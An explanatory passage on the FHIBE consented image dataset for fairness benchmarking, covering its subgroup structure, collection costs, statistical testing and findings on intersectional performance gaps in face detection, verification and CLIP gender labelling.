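Researchers now have more detailed data for such tests. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants consented to this use of their pictures and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin type together divide the collection into 1,234 groups. The largest group has 1,129 photographs, but the median group has only 9.

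Photographing enough people from every group would be expensive. The team paid nearly $308,500 to collect 28,703 photographs but didn't keep them all, so each one it kept cost about $30. At that price, photographing 500 people from each of the 1,234 groups once would cost about $18 million, not counting legal work, checking, or the work of finding people from the rarest groups.

Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, including detecting faces and judging whether two photographs show the same person. The largest gaps were between groups defined by several attributes. For example, performance differed much more between groups defined by both skin type and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of them. Chance would produce some of this increase, because combining attributes makes the groups smaller.

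The researchers looked for the best- and worst-served groups only among those with at least ten people. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 100 groups, there are 4,950 pairs, so the threshold falls to about 0.00001. This guards against false alarms, but the test will miss many real gaps that involve small groups.

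Across the tasks, the worst-served groups more often included older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But individual models could differ sharply. RetinaFace, a face detector, did worst on people of African ancestry with type II skin who use "he". Another detector, MTCNN, did best on people with the same ancestry and skin type who use "she", and worst on people of European ancestry with type IV skin who use "he". Each group's share of one popular dataset could not predict both rankings. The detectors' own training data or their designs might explain them.

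The detailed labels also helped identify attributes behind some of the gaps. When CLIP labelled people's gender, it made the fewest errors on people whose hair fitted a stereotype, such as those who use "he" and have short hair. An interaction like this could have produced the *Gender Shades* results, though the finding doesn't show that hairstyle caused them. In face verification, accuracy was lower for people who use "she", and the researchers traced the difference to their more varied hairstyles. They suggest that developers could make such a model less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of particular demographic groups.
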